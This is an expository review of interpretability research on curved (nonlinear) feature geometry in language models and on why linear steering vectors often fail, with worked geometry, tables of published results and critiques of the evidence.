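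The researchers would also need to know how many nonlinear features their methods miss. They could estimate this by planting artificial circles and onion codes in real activations and counting how many their methods recover. Suppose they examine 500 concepts, classify ten as nonlinear, and recover half of the planted examples. If there are no false alarms and real features are as easy to find as planted ones, the best estimate is 20 nonlinear concepts, or 4%, rather than 2%.

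A few hundred concepts could be a large enough sample. If a method that missed nothing found no nonlinear features among 300 randomly chosen concepts, we could be 95% confident that the true rate was below about 1%. If the true rate were 5%, the same sample would contain about 15 nonlinear features. Most of the work would be defining 300 concepts precisely enough to label and edit, and repeating the tests across layers and models.

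## What goes wrong when a curved feature is steered in a straight line?

A steering vector makes the same change to every activation. This works for a feature like disc ownership in Othello, where one vector can turn "theirs" into "mine" on any board. But when weekdays are arranged in a circle, the step from each day to the next points in a different direction, so no single vector can take every day to the one after it.

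### Moving the week forward with one vector

Suppose a model places the seven days evenly around a circle of radius 1, with Monday at angle 0 and neighbouring days 51.4 degrees apart. Adding the Monday-to-Tuesday vector to Monday gives Tuesday. Adding it to Thursday, at 154 degrees, should give Friday, at 206 degrees, but instead gives a point at radius 1.76 and angle 136 degrees. The edit has moved the activation back towards Wednesday and far outside the circle.

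| Starting day | Radius after the edit | Angle after the edit | Nearest day by angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 1.00 | 51° | Tuesday |
| Tuesday | 1.58 | 81° | Wednesday |
| Wednesday | 1.86 | 109° | Wednesday |
| Thursday | 1.76 | 136° | Thursday |
| Friday | 1.32 | 165° | Thursday |
| Saturday | 0.63 | 198° | Friday |
| Sunday | 0.25 | 0° | Monday |

The vector moves only Sunday, Monday and Tuesday forward, and Sunday ends up at a quarter of the normal radius. Wednesday and Thursday stay where they were, while Friday and Saturday move back a day.

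Researchers often build a steering vector by averaging the differences between pairs of examples, but this doesn't help with a curved feature. For the days of the week, the pairs would be Monday and Tuesday, Tuesday and Wednesday, and so on round to Sunday and Monday. Each day is added once and subtracted once, so the seven "next day" vectors average to zero. The same happens on any closed loop. On an open curve, such as one for age, the average step depends only on the curve's two ends, not on how it bends between them.

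A vector chosen for one particular start and end reaches its target, but the path can pass far inside the circle. The midpoint of the straight path from Monday to Thursday is at radius 0.22, halfway in angle between Tuesday and Wednesday. If the model scores each day with a weighted sum, Tuesday's score there is 0.20, compared with 0.90 at the same angle on the circle. A word unrelated to weekdays, whose score doesn't depend on the circle, could then score higher than all seven days.

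### Linear edits that still work

Adding a single vector can set the day to Thursday, although it can't advance every day by the same amount. Adding three times the Thursday direction to Monday gives a point at radius 2.14 and angle 143 degrees, which is nearest to Thursday. This works from any starting day because the added vector is three times as long as the original, which keeps the result within 19.5 degrees of the Thursday direction. The border with a neighbouring day is 25.7 degrees from that direction.

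The drawback is that the activation ends up at two to four times the normal radius. If the radius represents confidence, as the experiments on uncertain sentences suggested, the model may treat the day as more certain than any real text would make it. However, Gupta and colleagues found that the regions where small changes have little effect extend outwards from each day, beyond the ring. Overshooting along a day's ray may therefore do less harm than moving the same distance in another direction.

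A researcher who knows the plane of the circle can do better by overwriting the two coordinates. If the columns of *U* are two perpendicular unit vectors in that plane and *t* is the target day's position, the edit is

*x*′ = *x* − *UU*ᵀ*x* + *Ut*

This edit replaces the plane's contents with the new day, at the correct radius, and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. Engels and colleagues used this kind of edit to change the day in Mistral and Llama.

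To advance every day by one, the researcher can rotate the plane. A rotation by 51.4 degrees turns the point (*a*, *b*) into

(0.62*a* − 0.78*b*, 0.78*a* + 0.62*b*)

Rotating the circle is a linear operation because each new coordinate is a weighted sum of the old ones. The same rotation moves Monday to Tuesday and Thursday to Friday without changing the radius, so nobody needs to know which day the model started with. A single vector can set a value on a circle but can't shift one, while a matrix can do both if it is allowed to add a constant.

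In a real model, the rotation must also be around the right centre. The rest of a text shifts the whole weekday circle, by roughly 0.6 of its radius in Gupta and colleagues' data. A rotation around a fixed centre would therefore misplace the day by about half a radius, while neighbouring days are only 0.87 of a radius apart. The researcher would have to estimate the centre separately for each text.

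Steering also depends on which circle the model is using. Llama does calendar sums on its number circles, so rotating its month circle during the sum would do nothing useful. To change its answer to "four months after March" from July to June, Feucht and colleagues overwrote the sine and cosine on each number circle with the values for 6, June's number. On the circle with period 10, 6 is at 216 degrees, and on the circle with period 5 it is at 72 degrees.

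### Fitting a curve to follow

Ages and letters don't form circles, so rotation doesn't work for them. In work presented at ICML, Wurgaft and colleagues developed a more general method, *manifold steering*, which fits a curve through the model's activations and moves along it.

Their main experiments used Llama 3.1 8B and four kinds of question, about days, months, letters and ages. Examples are "What day is four days after Monday?" and "Alice is 7, Bob is 5 years older. How old is Bob?" They worked at layer 28 of 32, at the last token of the prompt, where the model is about to give its answer. They fitted two curves for each task:

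1. For the *activation manifold*, they reduced the activations to 64 principal components and averaged all those with the same correct answer. "Two days after Monday" and "three days after Sunday" both contribute to the average for Wednesday. They then drew a smooth curve, a cubic spline, through the averages in order, closing it into a loop for days and months.
2. For the *behaviour manifold*, they recorded the probability that the model gave to each possible answer, with one extra category for all other tokens. They averaged these distributions in the same way, took square roots, and drew another curve. Taking square roots makes the ordinary distance between two points a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ.

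To steer from Tuesday to Friday, they replaced the model's activation with each of 50 points along a path between the average activations for the two days and recorded the output. The path followed the activation curve in manifold steering and a straight line in linear steering. They repeated this for up to 50 pairs of values per task, with 16 prompts each.

Along the curve, probability moved steadily from each day to the next, while along the straight line it jumped between days that are not neighbours, which the researchers call "teleportation". Near the midpoint of the straight line, unrelated tokens sometimes became more likely than any single answer. Goodfire's *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks* shows this for a path from Monday to Friday, where the straight line leads the model to predict words that aren't days.

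The averages lie in 64 dimensions, and this close to the output, each day probably has a direction partly its own. The midpoint of a straight path from Monday to Thursday would then contain some of the Monday and Thursday directions but little of Tuesday's or Wednesday's, which would explain the jumps. A flat circle would not explain them, because the path would still pass through the angles for Tuesday and Wednesday.

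### How unnatural are the outputs?

Wurgaft and colleagues call an output natural if it is close to the behaviour manifold, meaning that it resembles what the model produces without intervention. For two distributions *p* and *q*, the overlap is the sum of √(*pᵢqᵢ*) over all the possible answers. It is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they have nothing in common. The distance between them is

distance = −log(overlap)

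Each total is the distance from an output to the nearest point on the behaviour manifold, summed over the 50 points on a path. Lower totals are better. The last two columns convert the totals into an average overlap per point by dividing by 50 and reversing the logarithm.

| Task | Total, manifold | Total, linear | Overlap, manifold | Overlap, linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Days | 0.34 | 0.93 | 99% | 98% |
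| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 | 99% | 98% |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 | 95% | 87% |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 | 90% | 76% |

Manifold steering was better on every task, by an average factor of 2.8. That factor is relative, though, and the overlaps show that outputs were much closer to natural on some tasks than on others. For days and months, the outputs on the straight path were close to natural on average, so any serious damage must be confined to a short stretch of the path. For ages, the straight path was much worse, and even the curved path was some way from natural.

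The two methods also differed in how much of the activation they replaced. Linear steering replaced all of it, while manifold steering replaced only the 64 principal components and kept the rest of the prompt's activation. Some of manifold steering's advantage could therefore come from preserving information about the prompt. Steering along a straight line within the same 64 dimensions would have isolated the effect of the curve.

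Both paths also end at the average for the target answer, so the route makes no difference to someone who only wants the model to say "Friday." It matters to someone who wants to move a quantity part of the way, such as making a character somewhat older, or who doesn't know how far to push.

### Working backwards from the outputs

Wurgaft and colleagues also argue that the activation and behaviour manifolds have the same geometry. They measured the distance between pairs of points along each curve and found that the two sets of distances were highly correlated. Straight-line distances between activations matched distances along the behaviour manifold less well.

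In another test, they started with a path along the behaviour manifold and searched for activations that would produce the outputs along it. They then measured how closely the path formed by these activations followed the activation manifold, using an R² score on which 1 is a perfect match.

| Task | Distance correlation, along the curve | Distance correlation, straight | R² of the path found by search | R² of a straight path |
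|---|---|---|---|---|
| Days | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.42 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.75 | 0.32 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.23 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 | 0.47 | 0.24 |

The distance correlations are weaker evidence than they look. Both curves pass through the same answers in the same order. If the steps along each curve are roughly equal, the distance between two ages along either curve is nearly proportional to the number of years between them, so the correlation has to be near 1. This would happen even if the average activation for each age were a random point, because random points in many dimensions are all about equally far apart. For the same reason, the straight-line distances between those points would correlate poorly with anything.

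The search is a better test because it could have found some other route. It started from a straight line and ended up closer to the curve on all four tasks. For months, letters and ages, the researchers added a small penalty for points on the path whose distance from the origin differed from that of the endpoints, which may have pushed the path away from the straight line. They didn't use this penalty for days, and the search still reached 0.77. The score of 0.47 for ages means that quite different activations can produce nearly the same sequence of outputs, so the fitted curve isn't the only good route.

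### Grids, uncertainty and a toy car

The method also works on surfaces. Wurgaft and colleagues assigned unrelated nouns to the squares of a five-by-five grid and gave Llama a 2,048-word random walk, in which each word was a neighbour of the one before. Earlier work had shown that if such a walk is long enough, a model arranges its activations like the grid. Steering along one dimension of the fitted surface changed the row and left the column almost unchanged, while linear steering jumped from one end to the other. A nine-by-nine cylinder gave similar results. The grid existed only in the prompt, so the model cannot have learned its layout from word statistics in training.

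The researchers asked the larger Llama 3.1 70B about days up to 20 days ahead. The model was less certain about larger additions, and grouping its activations by the size of the addition revealed a stack of weekday circles. Steering around one circle kept the days in order, while the circles for larger additions gave more spread-out answers. In principle, someone could change the answer by moving around a circle and separately change the model's confidence by moving between circles.

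They also trained a small network to predict the next video frame in Mountain Car, a simulation in which a car rocks back and forth to escape a valley. When they moved an activation along the fitted curve, the decoded frames showed the car travelling smoothly up the hill. When they moved it along the straight line instead, the car blurred and then jumped to its destination.

The pictures from this experiment are more informative than the numbers. The researchers calculated the "behaviour", a distribution over positions, from the distance between an activation and points on the activation manifold. Leaving the curve therefore changes the distribution by construction, so the 0.99 correlation between the two curves is unsurprising. The network's own decoder produced the blurred frames, so they are separate evidence that the straight path goes wrong.

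### Changing what a model expects

Steering along a straight path can also cause unintended changes. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.2 1B long lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution (a bell curve). After about 100 numbers, the model's probabilities for the next number closely matched the distribution. The researchers treat these probabilities as the model's belief about the list's mean and standard deviation (its spread).

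They kept the spread at 100 and varied the mean from 300 to 700. The average activations formed a curve. Varying the spread with the mean fixed at 500 gave another curve, roughly perpendicular to the first. To steer a model from a mean of 300 to 500, they added half the vector from the 300 average to the 700 average to the last layer's activations. The mean moved as intended, but the spread grew well beyond 100. When they instead followed a spline through the averages, the mean reached 500 and the spread stayed close to 100.

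Two calculations help explain why this result was not inevitable. If the steered output were an equal mixture of the two original distributions, its mean would be 500 and its spread would be √(100² + 200²), or about 224. But the model's last step works with logits, and the logit for the number *n* under a normal distribution with mean μ and spread σ is, apart from a constant,

μ*n*/σ² − *n*²/(2σ²)

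With σ fixed, the logits change linearly with μ, so averaging the logits for means of 300 and 700 gives exactly the logits for a mean of 500 with the same spread. If we ignore the rescaling before the output, a model could therefore have stored the mean as a direction in its last layer. Adding half of the steering vector from 300 to 700 would then have produced a mean of 500 with the same spread. Llama learned a curve even though the task doesn't require one.

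The model's spread can also widen without steering when the evidence changes. When Sarfati and colleagues switched the mean of the numbers from 300 to 700 partway through the list, the model's expected mean changed quickly, but its spread widened and took about 300 more numbers to settle. The halfway point on the straight path might resemble this kind of uncertainty. If so, the edit would be wrong for someone who wants a confident 500, but the model would not necessarily be malfunctioning.

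The experiment also gives evidence against composition as addition, one of Olah's two properties. If the mean and the spread were separate features that add together, the researchers could have predicted the activation for any combination of the two from the two curves. Such predictions were good near the point where the curves cross but worse for combinations far from it. However, the researchers chose the mean and spread as the two variables, and some other pair might add better.

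Linear probes could still tell the means apart, with an accuracy of 87% in the first layer and 99% in the last, but they did not provide a straight direction for changing the mean alone. Steering along the difference between the probes for 300 and 700 also widened the spread. Sarfati and colleagues then steered with a gradually changing mixture of probe directions, which kept the spread steady only between about 300 and 500.

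### An independent reproduction

*belief manifolds and how to steer along them*, posted on the forum LessWrong in May 2026, describes an attempt to reproduce the study as a project for an AI safety course. The attempt reproduced the main steering result, that the straight path increased the spread while the spline preserved it. It also reproduced the finding that the two curves do not add together.

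The reproduction gave weaker support for two findings about the probes. Sarfati and colleagues reported that they could accurately predict the probe for one mean from the probes for neighbouring means. The reproduction found a much weaker match, even with their own code. They also reported that the probes suddenly needed fewer dimensions in the last layer. This drop disappeared when the reproduction trained the probes with a different optimisation method, so the original training method at least partly caused it.

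The reproduction used the same model and task, so it confirms the calculation but doesn't show that other beliefs behave the same way. Sarfati and colleagues say their results are limited to numbers, and that continuous quantities are harder to identify in ordinary language.

### Is there really a curve between the points?

A smooth curve can pass through any seven points in any order, so fitting one doesn't show that the model has a continuous feature. *Single Token Geometry 04*, a May 2026 Substack critique, makes the related objection that Wurgaft and colleagues fitted curves to traces left by the network's computation and called them manifolds, without defining the object that produces the traces or explaining why moving along it should be meaningful. It also objects that they don't explain mathematically why the two manifolds match.

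According to *Single Token Geometry 04*, the critic asked the company on X to define "manifold" and was told that it is a surface that looks like flat space close up. That is the standard informal definition, but it fits any smooth curve, so it doesn't answer the objection. The critic promotes a rival theory, Deep Manifold, but the critique offers no experiment that favours it. Wurgaft and colleagues describe how they construct their curves in enough detail for someone to repeat the work. The part of the objection that matters for steering is whether the points between the averages represent anything in the model.

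Gupta and colleagues tested this by building the weekday curve in the same way and steering along it at layer 2 instead of layer 28. The output changed in steps, barely moving near each day and changing quickly in between. At layer 28, the change was smoother, as Wurgaft and colleagues had found. The steps became more pronounced as the effect of the early edit passed through the later layers.

One possible explanation for the steps is that the model has to choose among seven separate words. To test this, Gupta and colleagues used sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train", where weekday names had only 2% of the next-token probability, compared with 74% in the arithmetic prompts. They also tried removing all weekday words from the output. The steps became smaller but did not disappear. The steps also appeared with the original arithmetic prompts.

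Following the curve takes the model through the days in the right order, but at an early layer the change is closer to seven discrete steps than to a smooth progression. The smooth change at layer 28 may reflect how the model turns activations into probabilities more than how it represents time. The steps may matter less for a list's mean or a person's age, because many values lie close together, with smaller gaps between them.

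### What someone must know before steering

Manifold steering requires much more information than a steering vector does. To fit the curve for ages, Wurgaft and colleagues needed hundreds of prompts with known answers and the correct order of the ages. For days and months, they could work out the order from the angles of the averages, but computing the averages still required the answers. They also had to know whether to fit a loop, an open curve or a surface. They list the lack of an unsupervised method as a limitation.

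*Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (2026) tries to remove the need for labels by using an autoencoder to learn the activation manifold from the data. Checking that the steering worked still requires labels, because the paper measures naturalness with the behaviour manifold that Wurgaft and colleagues defined, which depends on knowing which outputs belong to which answer.

The tasks were also well suited to showing a benefit. Researchers already knew or had good reason to expect that the concepts were ordered, and the model's answers were values of the concept itself, so an error in the path showed up directly in the next token. Wurgaft and colleagues acknowledge both points, and say it is still untested whether more abstract concepts, such as sycophancy, have a geometry that this method could find. They still suggest that the usual problems of linear steering, including incoherent text and side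 effects, come from assuming that activation space is flat. Their experiments show that ignoring a curve can cause such problems, but not that it causes most of them.

An ordinary steering vector may work well enough for small edits to gently curved features. In the artificial data used for *Curveball Steering*, where the curvature ranged from 0.1 to 20, linear steering broke down badly only above about 8, and its results got worse as the steering got stronger.

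Much of the evidence comes from one group. Many of the researchers on the weekday, arithmetic and belief studies work at Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability, and several worked on more than one of the papers. Goodfire's *The Neural Geometry Series* (2026) presents curved geometry as a way to understand and control AI systems. Because the researchers released their code, the problem with the probes could be found in the LessWrong reproduction. But that reproduction did not cover the weekday experiments, and Gupta and colleagues, who are outside the company, found the steps when they tested the weekday curve.

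## Does nonlinearity explain why steering vectors often fail?

Researchers knew the order of the weekdays and ages before they fitted a curve to them. Developers mostly want to control traits such as truthfulness, sycophancy and tone, and nobody knows in advance what shape these have inside a model. Steering vectors for such traits often fail, as they would if the traits were curved, but they can also fail for other reasons.

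### Building a vector and measuring its effect

The usual method starts with pairs of texts that differ in the trait. To build a vector for short-sightedness, for example, a researcher might ask the model whether it would prefer (A) 100 dollars after a week or (B) 10 dollars right now. The researcher runs the question once with "B" filled in as the answer and once with "A", and records the activation at the answer letter each time. The steering vector is the average difference over many such questions:

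*s* = average of [activation with the short-sighted answer − activation with the patient answer]

This is called a *difference-in-means* vector. To steer the model, the researcher adds λ*s* to its activations, where λ sets the strength.

To see whether the vector works, the researcher asks new questions and compares the model's logits for the two possible answers:

*m* = logit of the answer that shows the trait − logit of the other answer

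The vector works on a question if adding it raises *m*. *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and colleagues, 2024) defines *steerability* as the slope of a line fitted to the average *m* as λ goes from −1.5 to 1.5. A slope of 2 means that raising λ by 1 multiplies the odds of the intended answer by about 7. A question is *anti-steerable* if the vector pushes the model towards the opposite answer.

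### Vectors that work backwards

Tan and colleagues built steering vectors for 40 datasets, most of them about a model's personality or attitudes, and tested them on Llama-2-7b-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14b-Chat. Some vectors worked well on average, but the effect varied widely across inputs. On several datasets, almost half the inputs were anti-steerable, meaning the vector had the opposite of its intended effect.

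Part of the variation came from the format of the questions. Some vectors worked better when the intended answer was "A", others when it was "B", and many worked better for "Yes" than for "No". This bias remained even though the researchers had balanced the letters and words in the training pairs, which should have cancelled it out. A vector that only pushed a model towards "B" would backfire on half the questions, which is about the rate in the worst datasets. On other datasets, the format explained little of the variation.

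Datasets that were hard to steer in one model were usually hard to steer in the other, with a rank correlation of 0.77, so the cause is unlikely to be an accident of one model's training. Tan and colleagues suggest that the datasets may have been too small or too poor, that the models may not represent some behaviours linearly, or that they may represent what we call one behaviour as several separate ones. One of the researchers later said that the results had moved him only slightly towards rejecting the strong form of the linear representation hypothesis, and that this was not a rigorous conclusion.

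### What predicts success

In his master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025, posted online in February 2026), Braun looked for the cause in the training activations. He used 36 datasets of the same kind and the same Llama model, built each vector from 250 pairs, and tested it on 500 questions. Steering moved the model the wrong way on about a third of the test questions, with the share ranging from 3% to 50% across datasets.

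Two properties of the activations predicted which vectors would work:

- *Directional agreement* is the average cosine similarity between the steering vector and the individual differences that went into it. It is high if every pair of answers differs in roughly the same direction.
- *Separability* measures how far apart the two kinds of answer lie along the steering vector, divided by how spread out each kind is.

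Datasets that scored higher on either measure had larger steering effects and fewer anti-steerable questions, and both relationships were statistically significant.

The lengths of the vectors show how much the pairs varied in direction. In the most steerable datasets, the difference between two answers was on average about twice as long as the steering vector. In the least steerable, it was more than four times as long, because the differences largely cancelled out when averaged. If all the differences in a dataset have the same length, these ratios correspond to average cosine similarities with the steering vector of about 0.5 and less than 0.25, so even in the most steerable datasets, a typical pair pointed about 60 degrees away from the vector.

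Braun concludes that a single vector is too simple to approximate behaviours that models often represent nonlinearly. However, low agreement can also occur when the behaviour is perfectly linear. Suppose the behaviour has a direction *b*, and the letters "B" and "A" differ by a vector *t* at right angles to it. Subtracting the answer without the trait from the answer with it gives *b* + *t* when "B" shows the trait and *b* − *t* when "A" does. If *t* is about four times as long as *b*, each difference has a cosine similarity of only about 0.25 with *b*, although the average difference in a balanced dataset is exactly *b*.

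Braun's test of different training prompts also makes agreement look less likely to be the cause. Adding instructions or worked examples to the training prompts greatly increased agreement among the differences, perhaps because the same text preceded every question. Yet none of the seven kinds of prompt steered consistently better than the others, and 29% to 43% of test questions still moved the wrong way. Braun takes this as evidence that the problem lies in how the model represents the behaviour, not in the training data, but it is also a case where agreement rose and steering did not improve. He acknowledges that the test format may have favoured vectors trained on the original kind of prompt.

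For the least steerable datasets, activations for the two kinds of answer overlapped along the steering vector, but a trained linear classifier could separate them completely. This is only weak evidence that a good linear direction exists and that averaging fails to find it, because the classifiers were scored on their own training data of 1,000 activations with 4,096 entries each. A linear boundary can almost always separate so few points in so many dimensions, even if the labels are random.

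*Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, 2025) found that, across 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B, the size of the gap between positive and negative examples did not predict how strongly the steered model showed the trait (correlation −0.045). This doesn't necessarily contradict Braun, whose measure also accounts for the spread within each group.

In the thesis, Braun also calls the strong form of the linear representation hypothesis "almost certainly false" for language models, but says that directions approximate some features well and often work over a useful range of strengths. He bases this on his review of earlier work, including the onion codes and weekday circles, not on his steering experiments. The version he rejects is unusually demanding, since it requires every feature to have a direction that stays the same in all contexts and doesn't overlap with any other.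 His own results are correlations, and he didn't test a nonlinear edit. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025), a shorter paper on the same experiments, says it is unclear whether the findings would hold for more flexible steering methods.

### Good at detecting, bad at steering

People mostly want steering to change how a model writes, which multiple-choice questions don't measure. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested this on two Gemma 2 models, using lists of 500 concepts such as the Golden Gate Bridge. Another language model gave each steered response three scores of 0, 1 or 2, for how well it included the concept, how well it followed the user's instruction and how fluently it read. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so a 0 on any of them makes the overall score 0.

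Prompting the model to include the concept beat every steering method tested. Yet difference-in-means vectors were among the best methods for detecting whether a text contained a concept. Jin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Steering Vector*, list these steering scores for layer 20:

| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.73 | 1.08 |
| ReFT-r1 (a vector trained for steering and detection) | 0.51 | 0.63 |
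| Difference in means | 0.18 | 0.32 |
| One SAE direction | 0.15 | 0.19 |

A vector can detect a concept through features that tend to accompany it, but steering with that vector changes those features too. Suppose flattering replies also tend to be cheerful, and the difference-in-means vector is *c* + 2*b*, where *c* is flattery and *b* is cheerfulness. The vector detects flattery well as long as the two occur together. But using it to increase flattery by 3 units also increases cheerfulness by 6, so the model may become overly cheerful before it starts to flatter.

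The training data in *AxBench* could easily cause this kind of mixing. GPT-4o mini wrote the examples that contained a concept, while the Gemma model being steered wrote most of the examples without it. The average difference between the two sets of examples therefore includes any difference in style between the two models.

A direction that detects a feature well can also fail to steer the model, as happened for the Othello board in the last layers of Hazineh's model. Garg and colleagues proved that the direction that best detects a feature can differ from the one that stores it. Both can happen without a curved feature.

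The most useful comparison for judging nonlinearity is between ReFT-r1 and difference in means. Both methods steer by adding a single vector learned from the same small set of examples. But ReFT-r1 trains its vector to make the desired responses more likely, and it scores nearly three times as high on the smaller model and twice as high on the larger one. Much of the failure of difference-in-means vectors on this benchmark therefore comes from choosing the wrong direction.

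SAE directions have the same problem. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) selected directions by their effect on the model's output and nearly tripled the steering score that *AxBench* had reported for SAEs on Gemma 2 9B. At layer 31, the selected directions did better than all the other methods that edit activations.

### Noise, strength and other rival causes

Random noise in the training pairs does not convincingly explain the steering failures Braun found. For most of his datasets, a vector built from 150 pairs had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with one built from 500, so more pairs of the same kind would hardly have changed the vector. More data can help in other cases, though. Bas and Novak found that they could steer more strongly toward a "vegan" persona before text quality collapsed when they built the vector from more examples.

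Changing the prompt causes further failures. When Tan and colleagues added instructions that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour, most vectors that had worked before still worked, but less well on average. The more the new prompt changed the model's ordinary behaviour, the worse they worked. That is a problem because people usually steer a model to do something it would not normally do. But new prompts can't explain why some questions from the same dataset as the training pairs were anti-steerable.

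The choice of layer probably explains little about why steering fails in these studies. Tan and colleagues tried every layer and found that the best one was much the same across datasets, and Braun used the layer they chose.

Steering strength is a more serious problem. Bas and Novak found that a trait usually became more visible as they increased the strength, then faded as the text became incoherent. Averaged over all their trials, steering reduced relevance to the user's question to 44 out of 100, compared with about 80 for prompting.

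One strength may not even suit every word of a single response. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, measured what a prompt does to activations by running the same response with and without the instruction and subtracting. An instruction to be sycophantic changed the activations a lot at some tokens and barely at others, whereas an ordinary steering vector pushes equally hard everywhere. They therefore trained an edit of the form

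*x*′ = *x* + α · ReLU(*w* · *x* + *b*) · *v*

The direction *v* is fixed, and the middle term sets the strength of the push at each token based on the activation *x*. This method outperformed existing steering methods on three benchmarks and compared favourably with prompting on *AxBench*. The rule for the strength is nonlinear, but steering the trait still requires only one direction.

A vector may also fail because the model needs knowledge that the vector doesn't supply. Bas and Novak compared steering with prompting on several types of behaviour, scoring how well Llama's responses showed each one:

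| Behaviour | Steering | Prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviour, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Personas, such as a pirate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Bas and Novak suggest that personality is a general tendency that a vector can strengthen, whereas imitating Marie Curie also requires facts about her life. If so, the traits that developers most want to control are among the easier ones to steer, although steering still makes responses less relevant and fluent.

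### Does a curved edit work better?

A researcher could test whether curvature causes the failures by training a linear and a nonlinear edit on the same data and comparing them on new inputs. The nonlinear edit should do better if the model represents the trait along a curve, but both should fail if the cause is noisy training pairs or knowledge the model lacks.

*Curveball Steering* comes closest to this comparison for behavioural traits. Its method adds products of the activation's entries as extra coordinates, moves in a straight line in the enlarged space, and converts the result back into an activation, so the path is curved in the original space. Raval, Song and colleagues compared this method with a difference-in-means vector on two small models. The table gives the increase in the probability of choosing the behaviour, in percentage points, and the increase in a judge's score out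 of 100 for tone.

| Trait | Llama, curved | Llama, linear | Phi, curved | Phi, linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking | 47 | 16 | 14.9 | 2.9 |
| Wealth-seeking | 28 | 15 | 6.7 | 2.3 |
| Self-awareness | 24 | 14 | 25.4 | 0.6 |
| Accepting correction | 17 | 21 | 93.4 | 2.1 |
| Rudeness | 26.1 | 85.7 | 100 | 61 |
| Humour | 28.2 | 54.9 | 75 | 85 |
| Sadness | 19.5 | 15.4 | 100 | 85 |
| Excitement | 37.9 | 41.4 | 90 | 90 |

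The curved edit beat the linear edit in ten of the sixteen comparisons, lost in five and tied in one. It won seven of the eight comparisons for behaviours, while the results for tone were evenly split. Some of the reversals are hard to explain by a trait's shape alone. For rudeness, for example, the linear edit was far better on Llama, but the curved edit was far better on Phi.

These scores also reflect the maximum effect of each method and don't penalise incoherent text. It would be fairer to choose the steering strength on separate inputs and lower the score when steering damages the response.

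*Curveball Steering* also offers independent evidence of curvature, but it is weak. The researchers trained autoencoders on the activations and compared the shortest path along the learned surface with the straight-line distance between two points. They defined the path length in units of the activations and the straight-line distance in units of the autoencoder's internal code, so even a perfectly flat surface would look distorted if the two scales differed.

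More direct evidence comes from groups of similar activations. When the researchers built a separate vector for each group in one Llama dataset, the vectors pointed in noticeably different directions from the overall vector. *IDEEA* (2026) uses this kind of variation by choosing a steering direction for each input. Across six models, it roughly doubled the gain of the best competing method on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. The result held under cross-validation, where the test questions were not used to build the directions. This shows that one direction is not enough, but the trait need not be curved. "Truthfulness" might cover several behaviours, such as rejecting a myth and admitting ignorance, each with its own straight direction.

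Jin and colleagues make the boldest claim for nonlinear steering. Their method, FLAS, trains a small network to move an activation in several steps, with each step depending on where the previous one ended:

next activation = current activation + (*T*/*N*) × velocity

Here *T* sets the strength and *N* is the number of steps. The velocity depends on the current activation, the step, the other tokens and a description of the concept. If the velocity depended only on the concept, the method would reduce to adding a fixed vector.

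FLAS scored 1.015 on the smaller Gemma model for *AxBench* concepts absent from its training data, compared with 0.762 for prompting. On the larger model, FLAS scored 1.113 and prompting scored 1.091. Jin and colleagues conclude that effective steering requires edits that are nonlinear and vary between tokens.

But with only one step, which cannot follow a curved path, FLAS still scored 0.837 on the smaller model, so most of its advantage over older methods doesn't depend on following a curve. That single step can still vary with the activation, so it isn't a linear edit. FLAS also learned from up to 16,000 concepts, and it didn't overtake prompting until the number of training concepts reached somewhere between 1,900 and 5,500. Nobody trained a fixed-velocity version on the same data, so it's unclear how much the nonlinearity contributed.

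Linear methods have improved as well. *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (2026) treats a model's response to small changes as linear and uses that approximation to calculate its edits. On TruthfulQA, the paper's method raised Gemma 2 2B's score for answers that were both true and informative from 48.6 to 67.8, compared with 59.0 for adding a vector and 63.5 for ODESteer, a nonlinear method. But ODESteer did less damage to the model's general knowledge. The model scored 52.9 on a standard exam with ODESteer, compared with 48.8 with the paper's method and 35.3 with an added vector.

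This success shows that a nonlinear method can beat a simple vector without beating the best linear alternative. Truthfulness may still not have a single direction because, as Tan and colleagues point out, a function can be almost linear over short distances and curve over longer ones.

A decisive experiment would therefore need to compare more than two methods. It could train four edits on the same pairs: a fixed vector, one direction with a different strength at each token, a small set of directions chosen for each input, and a curved path. The researchers would tune each edit on separate data, then score both the trait and the quality of the text on new prompts. If varying the strength closed the gap between the fixed vector and the curved path, the fixed vector had the right direction but the wrong strength. If the small set of directions did as well as the curved path, the trait could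 be several linear features that share a name.
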